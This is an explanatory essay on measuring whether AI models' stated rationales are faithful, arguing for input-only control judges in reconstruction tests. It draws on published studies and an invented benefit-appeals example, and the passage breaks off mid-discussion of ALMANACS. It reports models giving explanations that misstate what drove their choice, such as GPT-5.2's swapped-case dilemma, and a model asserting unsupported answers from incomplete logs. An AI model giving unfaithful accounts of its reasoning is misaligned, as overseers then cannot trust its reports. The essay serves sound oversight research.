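# Input-only baselines for judges that reconstruct an AI verdict from its stated rationale

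## Why a reconstructed verdict needs a control

A language model that rules on a benefit claim, marks an essay or screens a job application can usually write a justification for its decision on request. The person affected, or an auditor, may have little other information with which to check the decision. But a model can write a convincing justification that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers call stated reasons faithful if they report the considerations that actually produced the verdict. They cannot observe those considerations directly, so they test for faithfulness indirectly. One such test is to give the stated reasons to a second AI model and see whether it can work out the decision from them.

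### The reconstruction test

The model under test, called the producer, receives a case containing everything it has to base its decision on, including the rules and the possible verdicts. It returns a verdict and a rationale, which is its stated reasons for that verdict. The tester then shows the case and the rationale, but not the verdict, to a separate model called the judge (some papers call it a simulator or a predictor), which has to name the producer's verdict. The judge's score is the share of verdicts it matches over many cases. The score doesn't depend on whether the producer's verdicts were correct, so if the producer refused an appeal that it should have allowed, the judge scores by answering "refused".

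The test is based on the idea that a competent reader should be able to reach a verdict from reasons that really lead to it, but not from boilerplate.

In an invented example, a producer rules on 400 benefit appeals, refusing 300 and allowing 100. A judge that reads each case with its rationale names the producer's verdict in 352 of them, or 88%. When the tester removes the rationales and runs the same judge on the same cases, it still matches 312, or 78%, because it could predict most verdicts from the rules and the appellant's file. The rationales added a net 40 matches. A program that read nothing and always answered "refused" would match 300, or 75%, so the judge's 88% is only 13 points above what is possible without reading anything.

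The idea of scoring an explanation by how well it lets a reader predict a model's output, now usually called simulatability, comes from interpretability research. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed an experiment called forward simulation, in which a person receives an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Their definition doesn't include a comparison with a person who lacks the explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made that comparison by having people predict a model's outputs on the same items before and after seeing explanations. They also designed the tests so that participants could not succeed simply by guessing the true label. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, applied the control to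 explanations written in ordinary language. They used a small language model as the judge and compared its success with the explanation against what they called an input-only baseline.

### How a judge can succeed

Hase and colleagues used a causal diagram to argue for the baseline. A judge's success depends on the case itself, any wording in the rationale that gives the verdict away, and the substance of the reasons, and a plain accuracy figure does not separate their effects.

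The case matters because the judge has a prior, the answer it would give from its own knowledge and the case before reading any rationale. If an appellant in the invented example filed two months late and offered no excuse, almost any judge will predict a refusal. A prior can predict the producer's answer surprisingly well even where that answer is wrong. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as programs that infer a person's occupation from a short biography. In the condition with the least information, the judge had only a description of the task, the names of the classes and the text to classify. The classifier was right on exactly half of the test items, so a judge that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets the judges scored above 0.7, which requires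 reproducing at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. Adding explanations changed the scores only a little. The judges were fairly small models (up to 15 billion parameters, with no extended reasoning), so the exact figures may not hold for stronger ones.

The second way a judge can recover the verdict without following the reasoning is through leakage, where the rationale states or paraphrases the verdict. For example, "The appeal therefore fails" gives away the verdict whatever comes before it. Hase and colleagues estimated that people's own written explanations give away the answer about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% of the time on a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They did not count this as a fault in the explanations, since a good explanation often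 ends in its conclusion. But it is a fault in the measurement, because the judge would score a match on three sentences of nonsense followed by "refused".

The tester hopes to detect the effect of the reasons' content. Suppose an appeal in the invented example rests on a doctor's letter, and the rationale includes the remark that the letter describes a period after the one under review. A judge that would otherwise have allowed the appeal can combine that remark with the rules and refuse it. The match then depends on information from the rationale. But the producer may have considered the period the letter covers only after reaching the verdict, which is one reason a successful reconstruction does not prove that the rationale is faithful.

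Results from Hase and colleagues show how much a plain accuracy figure can mislead. On the commonsense questions, explanations from one of their models let the judge name the model's answer 92.3% of the time, compared with 90.1% for human explanations. After the researchers subtracted the input-only baseline and adjusted for leakage, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3. The margin of error was about 4 points, so the model's explanations had no detectable benefit.

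### The three conditions

To separate these influences the tester runs the judge with different parts of the material hidden.

| Condition | What the judge sees | What can produce a match, apart from luck |
|---|---|---|
| Full-rationale | The case and the rationale | The judge's prior, leakage, the content of the reasons |
| Input-only | The case | The judge's prior |
| Rationale-only | The rationale | Leakage, or reasons complete enough to stand alone |

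The baseline is the share of verdicts the judge matches in the input-only condition, and the gap is the share it matches in the full-rationale condition minus the baseline. In the invented example, the baseline is 78% and the gap is 10 percentage points. Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of the judge's prior but not leakage, which enters with the rationale. A 10-point gap could therefore come from good reasons, from verdicts restated in other words, or from a mixture of the two.

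The rationale-only condition helps with that, but it cannot replace the input-only control. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained separate models for all three conditions. One of their commonsense questions asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the human rationale reads "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." A reader who sees only the rationale and the answer choices ("have fun", "tasty", "indigestion") has to guess the question. On the harder version of that dataset, models reached 68.6% accuracy from human rationales alone and 80.8% with the question added. The gap was smaller on the sentence-inference task (97.7% against 98.7%), probably because the people who wrote those rationales were told to make them self-contained. A low rationale-only score therefore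 doesn't necessarily mean the reasons are poor, because some sound rationales make sense only when read with the case.

The choice of answer to score against also matters. Wiegreffe and colleagues scored their models against the correct answer, whereas a reconstruction test scores against the producer's answer. On the harder commonsense set, adding human rationales to the question raised accuracy by 19.1 points, while adding rationales that a model had written for its own answers lowered it by 6.1 points. Part of that drop may come from rationales that led the reader to the model's own wrong answer, which a reconstruction test would count as a success.

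Recent papers continue to report high rationale-only figures. *READER* (2026) describes a system that detects AI-written text and explains each verdict. A simple statistical classifier could predict the system's verdict from the rationale alone, even after the researchers deleted the words "AI" and "human". *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) concerns models that judge whether an image is persuasive. It uses GPT-5 to decide whether a model's decision can be derived from its rationale, and GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on that question 99.6% of the time. Both measurements describe how closely the rationale and verdict are connected. To say what the rationale added, a tester needs to know how often a reader would have named the verdict from the text or image alone, and neither measurement provides that rate.

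### Same case or changed case

So far the judge has named the producer's verdict on the same case that the rationale explains. In most recent measurements, the judge instead reads the explanation of one case and predicts what the producer will do on a slightly altered one. In the invented example, the judge might read why the producer refused an appeal filed three weeks late and then predict its ruling on the same appeal filed three days late.

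*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the main argument for testing the judge on a changed case. If the judge predicts the verdict on the explained case, the explanation may already contain that verdict, which leaves the score without a clear meaning. A changed case forces the judge to generalise. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a judge will expect it to say the same of penguins, and that prediction can be checked. Chen and colleagues measured only how often predictions made with the explanation were correct. The closest they came to a control was forcing the model to write explanations for the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score clearly depends on what the explanation says, but we still don't know how well a judge would have done without one.

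Later studies added that comparison. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), human and AI judges predicted a model's follow-up answers first without its explanation and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also reports a gain from explanations, with GPT-5 mini as the judge. The largest test, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of original and changed questions, most of them about people or patients whose profiles differed in at most two features. Explanations raised the judges' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model that wrote them, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement over the baseline.

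The same-case test needs the same control, because without a run that omits the explanation, nobody can tell how much the explanation contributed. The lesson about priors applies too. Poché and colleagues also had their judges predict outputs on new items, with no explanation of the item in question, and a judge that can guess a classifier's output from the text alone can do so whether or not an explanation of that text exists.

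The sizes of the gains are hard to compare because the two controls differ. In Mayne and colleagues' changed-case baseline, the judge saw the original question, the producer's answer to it, and the changed question. For two patients who differ only in age, the answer about one is a strong hint about the other. A same-case control cannot include the producer's answer, since that is what the judge has to find. Leakage therefore has a different effect in each design. A rationale that merely restates the original verdict earns a full match in the same-case design but adds nothing in the changed-case design, where the judge has that verdict in both conditions. Same-case gaps should therefore be larger for reasons unrelated to the quality of the rationales, which makes the 3.8 to 10.8 points a poor benchmark for the 10 points in the invented example.

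The same-case test is also easier for an unfaithful rationale to pass. Mayne and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A judge reconstructing the first verdict from the stated principle would have answered "continue" and scored a match, so only the swapped case showed that the principle explained the choice poorly.

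The same-case version is still worth running. An auditor can apply it to past decisions without querying the producer again. It also avoids a problem with the changed-case version, which may require knowledge that the rationale didn't cover. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea by comparing their weights, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the judge has to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight.

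### Lumbroso's proposal

*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) applies the idea to the records that AI agents keep of their decisions. It proposes that agents record, with every consequential choice, the condition that would have reversed it, in a form that a third party can test. Lumbroso calls his test a reconstruction test, but in the terms used here it is a changed-case test. A reader, human or machine, who took no part in the work receives only the record and a stated change to the task, and predicts whether the agent's choice will change. The tester then queries the same model afresh on the original brief, once unchanged and once with the change, withholding the record both times, and compares the two choices to check the prediction.

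Lumbroso's worked example is a record about how users of a mobile app should log in. The agent has recommended renewable access tokens over two alternatives, one of which is a session that the server checks on every request. The record includes a reversal condition: if a security review requires that revoking someone's access take effect on the next request, the recommendation changes to the server-side session. He sets out four changes to the task, including that security requirement and a new colour scheme for the app. The reader should predict that the security requirement would flip the recommendation and that the colour scheme would not affect it.

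Lumbroso calls the colour scheme the control, and it is useful because it can reveal a choice that changes for no stated reason. But it controls for the change to the task, and every reader in the test still has the record. He acknowledges that showing a record improves oversight would require a comparison with a reader who has only the finished work and its evidence, which he has not run. He has not run the test itself on any case either, though he reports a collection of more than a thousand such records on which it could be run.

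The missing comparison could change how we should interpret a good score. An experienced engineer who had never seen the record would predict that a new colour scheme would not change the login method, and might well predict the switch to server-side sessions too, because instant revocation is a familiar reason for using them. A fair control would give a reader the brief, the options and the agent's choice, but not the rationale, the confidence statement or the reversal condition, and then ask about the same four changes.

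## Deciding what the control judge sees

The control judge gets the same prompt without the rationale, so the baseline depends heavily on what else the prompt contains. A control judge with a one-paragraph summary of an appeal will probably match fewer verdicts than one with the full file, the regulations and a sample of the producer's earlier rulings. Each addition to the prompt also changes what the gap measures.

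### From the case text to the producer's track record

The control judge should get the complete file that the producer received. Files are long, so sending a summary would cost less money, but it would lower the baseline and credit the rationale with any fact the summary left out. If the summary in the invented example omitted the filing date, a rationale saying that the appeal arrived two months late would look very informative, although anyone with the file could have read the date. The gap would then measure how much someone who has never seen the file learns from the rationale. That may interest an appellant who has only the decision letter, but it doesn't show that the reasons add anything to the facts.

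Leaving out the rules has a similar effect. A judge that isn't told the time limit for appeals has to rely on its general knowledge of benefit law. If the rationale cites the limit, the judge learns the rule as well as how the producer applied it. When the rules are included in both conditions, the baseline rises and the gap narrows to what the rationale reveals about how the producer applied them. Background figures in the producer's instructions are also part of the case. In one of Mayne and colleagues' tasks, the producer had to say whether a bank customer took up a savings offer. Its instructions stated that 10% of the people contacted had done so, and the judge's prompt repeated the figure.

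The control judge also needs the list of possible verdicts. If the producer can allow an appeal, refuse it or send it back for a fresh decision, a control judge that isn't told about the third option will never name it, while a judge that sees the rationale may infer it from the wording. This lowers the baseline, so part of the gap between the two judges comes from the missing option.

Some testers go further and hide the meaning of the verdicts behind labels such as "Class_1" and "Class_2", so that the judge cannot solve the task on its own. With no examples to show which label means what, the baseline should fall to chance. But Poché and colleagues wrote a deliberately empty explanation that only named the real class behind each label, and under hidden labels it outscored every other explanation of its type that they tested. The gap between the judge's scores with and without the explanation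 measured how well the explanation decoded the labels. For the appeals, the plain words "allowed" and "refused" are therefore the better choice.

The producer's overall refusal rate is a different kind of information because the producer never received it. In the invented example, the producer refuses 75% of appeals. If the judge assumes a lower rate, it will predict too many successes, and giving it the actual rate should raise the baseline. The gap then measures how much a rationale improves predictions about an individual appeal when the judge already has the overall rate. If the prompt omits the rate, part of the gap may come from the general severity of the rationales, which would lead the judge to predict refusals more often regardless of the individual reasons.

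Examples of earlier verdicts give the judge even more information, since they can show which kinds of appeal the producer treats harshly. Poché and colleagues ran controls with and without such examples and compared each explanation with the matching control. The examples made little difference to the scores on their tasks, perhaps because the judges could already solve most of the tasks themselves. The judge would have more to learn from examples if the producer had unusual habits. The examples must come from outside the 400 test appeals. They should normally appear without their rationales, because if the control judge has already read twenty of the producer's rationales, the gap measures only what one more adds.

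Suppose, in the invented example, that the tester adds the refusal rate and 20 earlier rulings to both prompts, and the judge now matches 330 verdicts without the rationale and 356 with it. The gap falls from 10 points to 6.5. Both figures are valid, but they measure how much the rationale helps different readers. The 10-point gap applies to a newcomer who has only the file and the rules, and the 6.5-point gap to a reader who also knows the producer's record. If the tester had added the extra material only to the control prompt, the gap would have been 352 minus 330, or 5.5 points. That figure would not measure the rationale's benefit to any reader, because the judge would lose the extra material when it gained the rationale.

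Every control should include the case text, the rules and the verdict list. A tester who can run a second control should add the refusal rate and the examples to it, and report the gap for each control.

### Why one prompt must contain the other

Two conditions are nested if one prompt contains everything in the other plus the item under test, as when one judge sees the case and the rationale and the other sees only the case. If one judge sees only the rationale and the other sees only the case, the conditions are not nested, because each judge has something the other lacks and the difference between their scores depends on both.

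*Conditional probing* (2021) addresses the same problem in interpretability research. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal representations to find out what information they contain. One way to assess a representation is to train one probe on it and another on some simpler input, then subtract the second score from the first. The paper instead proposes giving both probes the simpler input and only one of them the representation. The other gets a constant, such as a row of zeros, in its place. Because both probes have the simpler input, the representation gets no credit for information that input already contains.

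In the terms used here, write I(R → V) for the information about the verdict V that a given judge can extract from the rationale R, and I(C → V) for what it can extract from the case C. If the score is the negative cross-entropy, which rewards a judge for the probability it places on the right verdict, the two comparisons estimate different quantities:

- rationale alone against case alone: I(R → V) − I(C → V)
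- case plus rationale against case alone: I(R → V | C), the information the rationale adds for a judge that already has the case

A rationale that copies the most informative facts from the file can have a high I(R → V) and still add nothing once the judge has the file.

Shares of matched verdicts don't follow these formulas exactly, but subtraction shows how much the two comparisons can differ. The unnested difference is smaller than the gap by however much the case adds to the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained three sets of models that allow a comparison on real data. They scored the models against correct answers and used rationales written by people, but neither choice affects the arithmetic.

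| Task | Case alone | Rationale alone | Both | Rationale alone minus case alone | Both minus case alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 91.0% | 97.7% | 98.7% | 6.7 points | 7.8 points |
| Commonsense questions, easier set | 69.2% | 84.8% | 90.4% | 15.7 points | 21.3 points |
| Commonsense questions, harder set | 61.8% | 68.6% | 80.8% | 6.9 points | 19.1 points |

On the harder commonsense questions, the unnested comparison would measure little more than a third of what the rationales add, because many of them are hard to understand without the question. On sentence inference, where most rationales are self-contained, the two comparisons give nearly the same result.

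The unnested difference can also have the opposite sign from the gap. In the invented example, the remark that a doctor's letter describes a later period may be enough for a judge with the file to decide the appeal, but it is almost no help to a judge without the file. If every rationale were like that, the rationale-only judge might do no better than answering "refused" each time. It would then match 300 verdicts against the control's 312, and the unnested difference would be −3 points, while the gap is 10.

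### The two controls of Mayne and colleagues

The study by Mayne and colleagues shows that nesting alone doesn't determine what a control should contain. They took 1,000 question pairs from each of seven datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and dilemmas for self-driving cars. In the first six, each question is a table row turned into sentences, and its changed version is a closely similar row from the same table. Editing one feature at a time can easily create people who don't occur in the data, such as an executive in the lowest salary band, and using existing rows avoids this.

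The 18 producers came from five model families (Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3) and ranged from a 0.6-billion-parameter model to large commercial systems. Each producer chose between two answers and explained its choice. Five judges (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) then predicted its answer to the changed question, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers averaged the results across the judges to reduce the influence of any one judge's quirks.

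The main control included the producer's answer to the original question. In a supplementary experiment with the six Qwen 3 producers and three of the judges, the control judge saw only the changed question. Explanations helped under both controls, but the ranking of the producers changed. The smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest gain of all 18 producers under the main control, where its explanations raised the judges' accuracy from 65.7% to 69.5%. It had the highest gain of the six Qwen 3 producers when the control judge saw only the changed question.

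Mayne and colleagues trace the reversal to the model's behaviour. Qwen 3 0.6B almost always chose the same option throughout a dataset. On the bank-marketing questions, its answers matched the recorded outcome only 24.4% of the time, while most of the other producers exceeded 75%. A judge that sees only the new question predicts a more sensible answer and is often wrong, so the baseline is low. Once the judge sees the model's answer to a nearly identical question, it can predict the same answer again. Both comparisons are nested, but under the supplementary control the full prompt adds both the earlier answer and the explanation. The gain is the sum of their effects, and for this model most of it came from the earlier answer.

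A same-case control has to withhold the producer's answer, so in its basic form it gives the judge no more information about the producer's habits than the supplementary control did. Suppose the producer in the invented example instead refused 380 of the 400 appeals, almost regardless of merit. A judge given only the cases predicts reasonable rulings and matches 300. Rationales that lean against the appellant raise that to 376, a gap of 19 points, but one sentence stating that this producer refuses nearly everyone would have let the judge match 380. The best reason to run a second control, with the refusal rate or earlier verdicts included, is that it would expose this problem.

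### The producer's verdict or the correct one

The reconstruction test scores the judge against the producer's verdict, even where the rules require a different one. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe this as the usual measure, but they departed from it in another experiment, where they added increasing amounts of noise to a model's input to see whether its answers and rationales degraded together. At high noise, the output turned to gibberish and their judges could often no longer predict it, so they scored the judges against the correct answers, which were still available.

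They acknowledge that a low score on their measure may reflect the producer's wrong answers instead of poor rationales. A rationale for the producer's own answer should rarely make that answer harder to predict, so the usual measure should seldom fall below zero, but theirs often did. On sentence inference, the model that wrote the rationales was right 90.8% of the time, and its rationales scored −0.9 points. On the two commonsense sets, it was right 64.8% and 55.6% of the time, and its rationales scored −6.2 and −6.1. These figures are consistent with rationales for wrong answers lowering the scores, although the rationales may also have been worse on the harder tasks.

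In the invented example, scoring the judge against the correct verdict instead of the producer's can reverse the gap. Suppose the producer misreads a date and refuses an appeal that arrived in time, giving lateness as its reason. The control judge reads the date correctly and answers "allowed". Given the rationale, the judge infers the producer's mistake and answers "refused", which matches the producer's verdict but not the correct one. If 40 such appeals accounted for the whole gap and the judge's other answers stayed the same, switching the target to the correct verdict would change the gap from +10 points to −10, and the tester would conclude that informative rationales were harmful.

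A judge that predicts the classifier poorly can also look excellent if it is scored against the correct labels. On a set of film reviews, the judges that Poché and colleagues used gave the correct label nearly 100% of the time under every prompt. The classifier was right on only half of the test items, so the judges matched it about half the time. A tester who used the correct labels for scoring would have recorded a nearly perfect baseline and concluded that no explanation could improve on it.

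If correct verdicts are available, the tester can compute the gap separately for appeals the producer decided correctly and those it decided incorrectly. The target stays the same in both groups.

### Trained and prompted judges

In earlier studies, researchers usually trained a model to act as the judge and made the input-only version by leaving the rationale out of the training material. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) did this in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. Their explanations highlight the words or phrases in a text that most affected the output of the producer, a BERT or BART model (small language models that researchers adapt to a single task). For each explanation method, they trained a judge of the same design as the producer to predict the producer's outputs from texts with the highlights marked. They trained a baseline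 judge on the same texts without the highlights. The score was the difference between the two judges' performance on texts that neither had seen. Each judge was tested on the same kind of material it had trained on, so the absence of highlights was not new to the baseline judge.

An input-only judge trained on the producer's outputs learns how often the producer gives each answer and which inputs it tends to get wrong, so it already has the information that the refusal rate and the examples would supply. If a judge that also sees the rationale does better, the gap measures how much the rationale helps a reader who already knows the producer well. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained their judges on correct answers instead, so those judges learned the task but nothing about any particular producer's habits.

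Trained judges have practical drawbacks. Two training runs can produce somewhat different models by chance, which affects the measured gap. Training also requires many verdicts, and the 400 appeals in the invented example would leave few for the test. A judge trained on rationales may also learn that certain stock phrases accompany refusals, and then score well without following the reasons.

Recent work, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* and the studies by Mayne and colleagues and Poché and colleagues, mostly uses a general-purpose language model as the judge and changes only its prompt between conditions. This requires no training data, and because the judge is the same in both conditions, differences between two trained models can't contribute to the gap. But a prompted judge starts with broad general knowledge and no specific knowledge of the producer, so the choice of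 material for the control prompt matters more than it did for judges that learned the producer's typical behavior in training.

### Faults to check for

Two faults in the case files can spoil a control that looks sound on paper, and they push the gap in opposite directions.

A file may already contain the verdict, because caseworkers keep adding to it after the decision. A copy exported later may include the letter to the appellant, a status field reading "closed, refused" or a payment that began the following week. The control judge can then read the verdict, so the baseline approaches 100% and the gap shrinks towards zero however good the rationales are. The safest remedy is to use the saved input that the producer received. If the tester has only the later file, searching it for the verdict words and for dates after the ruling will catch most leaks. An unusually high baseline is a sign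 that the verdict may have leaked, although it may also mean that the cases are easy.

The opposite fault occurs if a rationale includes case information that is missing from the control's case text. Suppose the producer looked up the appellant's payment history in a separate database while deciding, and the tester's copy of the case doesn't include the result. If the rationale mentions a missed payment, it gives the judge a case fact that the control lacks, and a tester who relies on the gap between them will attribute that fact's effect to the reasons.

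The judge's answers may not reveal that its case text is incomplete. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the saved logs of AI agents working in a simulated bank. In one case an agent had read a bill, sent money to the account number on it and cited "in-3" as the basis for the payment. The models had to name the record that the citation referred to, or say that the evidence was insufficient. In one condition the researchers withheld the table linking labels such as "in-3" to records, which made the answer impossible to establish in 28 cases. One model, Sonnet, made an unsupported assertion in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers agreed with the full log. A judge in a reconstruction test may fill gaps in its case text in the same way, so a respectable baseline doesn't prove that the text was complete.

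Yun and colleagues could tell supported answers from lucky ones because a program worked out what each set of records could establish. A simpler method is to search the control's case text for every date, amount and name in the rationale. If an item is missing there but appears in the producer's saved input, its source document should go into both prompts. If it appears in neither, the producer probably invented or misread it, and the case text should stay as it is. The mistake may be the reason for the verdict, and adding it would give the control judge part of the rationale.

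## Choosing the cases and the judge, which set the baseline

Two testers can use identical prompts and still get different baselines, because the baseline also depends on which cases they pick and which model acts as the judge. The baseline limits how large the gap can be. With the invented example's baseline of 78%, the rationales can add at most 22 points. If the control judge had matched 380 of the 400 verdicts, they could have added at most 5.

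### Lopsided verdicts

In the invented example, counting matches separately for each verdict shows that the control judge learned more from the files than its overall match rate of 78% suggests. That rate is only three points above the 75% that a judge would get by answering "refused" every time.

| Judge (invented figures) | Refusals matched, of 300 | Allowances matched, of 100 | All matches, of 400 | Average of the two rates |
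|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "refused" | 300 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 300 (75%) | 50% |
| Input-only | 270 (90%) | 42 (42%) | 312 (78%) | 66% |
| Full-rationale | 282 (94%) | 70 (70%) | 352 (88%) | 82% |

The last column shows balanced accuracy, which gives the 100 allowances as much weight as the 300 refusals. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50% on it whatever the mix of verdicts. The rationales raised the match rate by 4 points on refusals and by 28 on allowances. Weighting the two groups equally makes the gap 16 points, compared with 10 for the plain match rate, which is closer to the refusal figure because there are three times as many refusals.

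The two gaps can have opposite signs. Suppose the rationales in the invented example were all stern but contained little about the individual appeal, and the judge matched 295 refusals and only 30 allowances. Its total would rise from 312 to 325, a plain gap of about 3 points, but the average of the two rates would fall from 66% to 64%. The rationales would have revealed that this producer is severe, but made the judge slightly worse at telling its allowances from its refusals.

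*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for the averaged figure in a related setting, where a judge is used to estimate how often other models break rules. In one of its examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the acceptable responses, while a rival caught 57% and passed 92%. The rival has higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because acceptable responses are so common, but the first judge has higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. Collot and colleagues trust the second ranking because the difference a judge measures between two models' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by a fixed factor, the judge's rate of flagging violations minus its rate of flagging acceptable responses. That factor, Youden's J, is balanced accuracy on another scale. In the invented example, the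 control judge answers "refused" on 90% of refusals and 58% of allowances, a difference of 32 points. With the rationales, the difference doubles to 64.

A tester who compares producers with different refusal rates similarly needs a figure that doesn't change with the refusal rate alone. For a single producer, the plain gap is still useful because it measures how many more verdicts a reader of ordinary appeals would get right. It makes sense to report both figures, along with the four counts behind them. The averaged figure is less reliable here because half of it depends on only 100 appeals. If the producer had a third option, such as sending an appeal back for a fresh decision, the tester would average three rates.

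Drawing equal numbers of refusals and allowances from the producer's verdicts would make the two figures the same. Balancing the correct verdicts may not balance the producer's. Mayne and colleagues drew their changed questions from groups with a mix of recorded outcomes, but their smallest producer, Qwen 3 0.6B, still gave the same answer almost every time.

### Cases the judge can solve by itself

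Suppose an independent panel reviewed the 400 invented rulings and found 340 of them correct. A judge that applied the rules perfectly without considering the producer would match those 340, or 85%. It would beat the control judge by 7 points without predicting anything specific to this producer.

Poché and colleagues chose their test items to remove that advantage. They divided six public datasets of film reviews, news stories, biographies and short texts expressing emotions into ten classification tasks. For each task they drew 40 texts, half of which the classifier had labelled correctly and half wrongly. They used 20 texts as examples and the other 20 as test items, and repeated the draw 50 times.

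If a judge matches a share *s* of the classifier's correct answers and a share *e* of its wrong ones, its expected score is (*s* + *e*)/2. A judge that solves the task perfectly (*s* = 1, *e* = 0) would score 0.5. The control scores above 0.7 mentioned earlier imply that *e* was more than 0.4 even if *s* was 1, and more than 0.5 if *s* was 0.9. A judge can reproduce these errors without any insight into the classifier. An ambiguous text may mislead both models in the same way, and when there are only two classes, any mistake by the judge on an item the classifier got wrong counts as a match.

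The experiment used seven types of prompt. Each described the task and named the classes, but none explained the text that the judge had to classify.

| Prompt | Examples with the classifier's answers | Explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | No | None | |
| B2 | Yes | None | |
| C1 | No | Concepts that matter for each class | B1 |
| C2 | Yes | Concepts that matter for each class | B2 |
| C3 | Yes | The same, plus the concepts behind each example's answer | B2 |
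| A | Yes | The words that most influenced each example's answer | B2 |
| R | Yes | A written rationale for each example's answer | B2 |

The four judges were Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. With the first three, average scores stayed between about 0.64 and 0.68 whatever the prompt. Concept explanations generally added one to three points. Highlighting influential words helped reliably only when Qwen was the judge, and written rationales gave no reliable gain over B2 with any of the three. With Llama, all five kinds of explanation lowered the score, and four of the drops were statistically significant.

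Adding material to the prompt usually did not change a judge's answer. Any two prompt types produced the same answer on 77% to 90% of the texts, even when one of them was B1, which contained only the class names. The content of the explanation also made little difference. In a task of telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one method described the dentist class with terms such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave only academic words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", marked as evidence against the class. Both methods had an average score of 0.712.

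The judges nearly always gave the correct label for the film reviews, whatever the prompt, so these were the clearest case of judges solving the task themselves. Explanations helped most on texts where the judge had to choose between anger, annoyance and neutral, or between admiration, approval and caring. People can easily confuse these emotions, and the classifier also separated them poorly. Control scores were lower on these texts, which left more room for explanations to raise the scores.

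Poché and colleagues conclude that their judges mostly answered the classification question themselves. They don't claim that the judges ignored the explanations, which may have contained little that the judges didn't already know. This is especially likely for the written rationales, because a separate small language model wrote them without access to the classifier's inner workings. Their failure to help is therefore weak evidence about rationales that a model writes for its own verdicts.

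The researchers also limit their conclusions to small judges like theirs, and to tasks that such models can solve from general knowledge or that appeared in their training data, which can also raise the baseline. A stronger judge might make better use of explanations, but it would also solve more of the cases without them.

Their main advice on choosing cases is to over-sample the producer's errors. In the invented example, the tester could take the 60 rulings that the panel found wrong and 60 of the correct ones. A judge that merely applied the rules would then match the producer's verdict in half the cases. This works only if someone has established the correct verdicts. The producer also errs far more often in this set than in ordinary appeals, so the tester should report the gap from this set alongside the gap from ordinary appeals, not instead of it.

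### Judges that share the producer's mistakes

Language models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In that collection, having the same developer added about 7 points, as did having the same basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

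Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. This overrated models that were less accurate than the one supplying the key, because shared mistakes counted as correct. Shared mistakes also raise a control judge's score. If the judge and the producer misread a regulation the same way, the judge will match the producer's wrong verdicts without seeing the rationale.

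Their measure doesn't transfer directly to the appeals, where only one wrong verdict is possible, so two wrong verdicts always match. The relevant question there is whether the two models err on the same cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined judges on datasets of human preferences between responses, and found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. Using a judge from a different company is still a sensible precaution, but it may not lower the baseline much.

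The overlap is greatest when the producer serves as its own judge. The control then amounts to asking the producer to decide the appeal again. If the invented producer reached the same verdict 95% of the time on a second reading, the baseline would be about 95%. The rationales could then raise the judge's accuracy by at most about 5 points, even if they were very informative to any other reader.

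### Cases that are harder to guess

Some researchers have tried to lower the baseline by designing cases that a judge can't answer from general knowledge. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt with the *ALMANACS* benchmark. They reasoned that if a question has a correct answer, an explanation that only teaches the subject will help a judge predict any model that is usually right. For example, a calculus lecture would make a model's calculus answers more predictable without revealing anything about the model. So they wrote yes/no questions without an agreed answer on twelve topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and power seeking.

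GPT-4 wrote several hundred scenarios per topic, each with five blanks that could take any of 15 phrases. For each topic, the researchers kept the 15 scenarios where a simple statistical model was worst at predicting the producer's answers. They also reserved some phrases for the test questions so that the judge couldn't succeed just by finding a near-copy among its examples. The judge, also GPT-4, saw the producer's answers to ten similar questions and estimated how likely the producer was to answer yes to a new one. In the explanation conditions, it also saw explanations of the ten examples.

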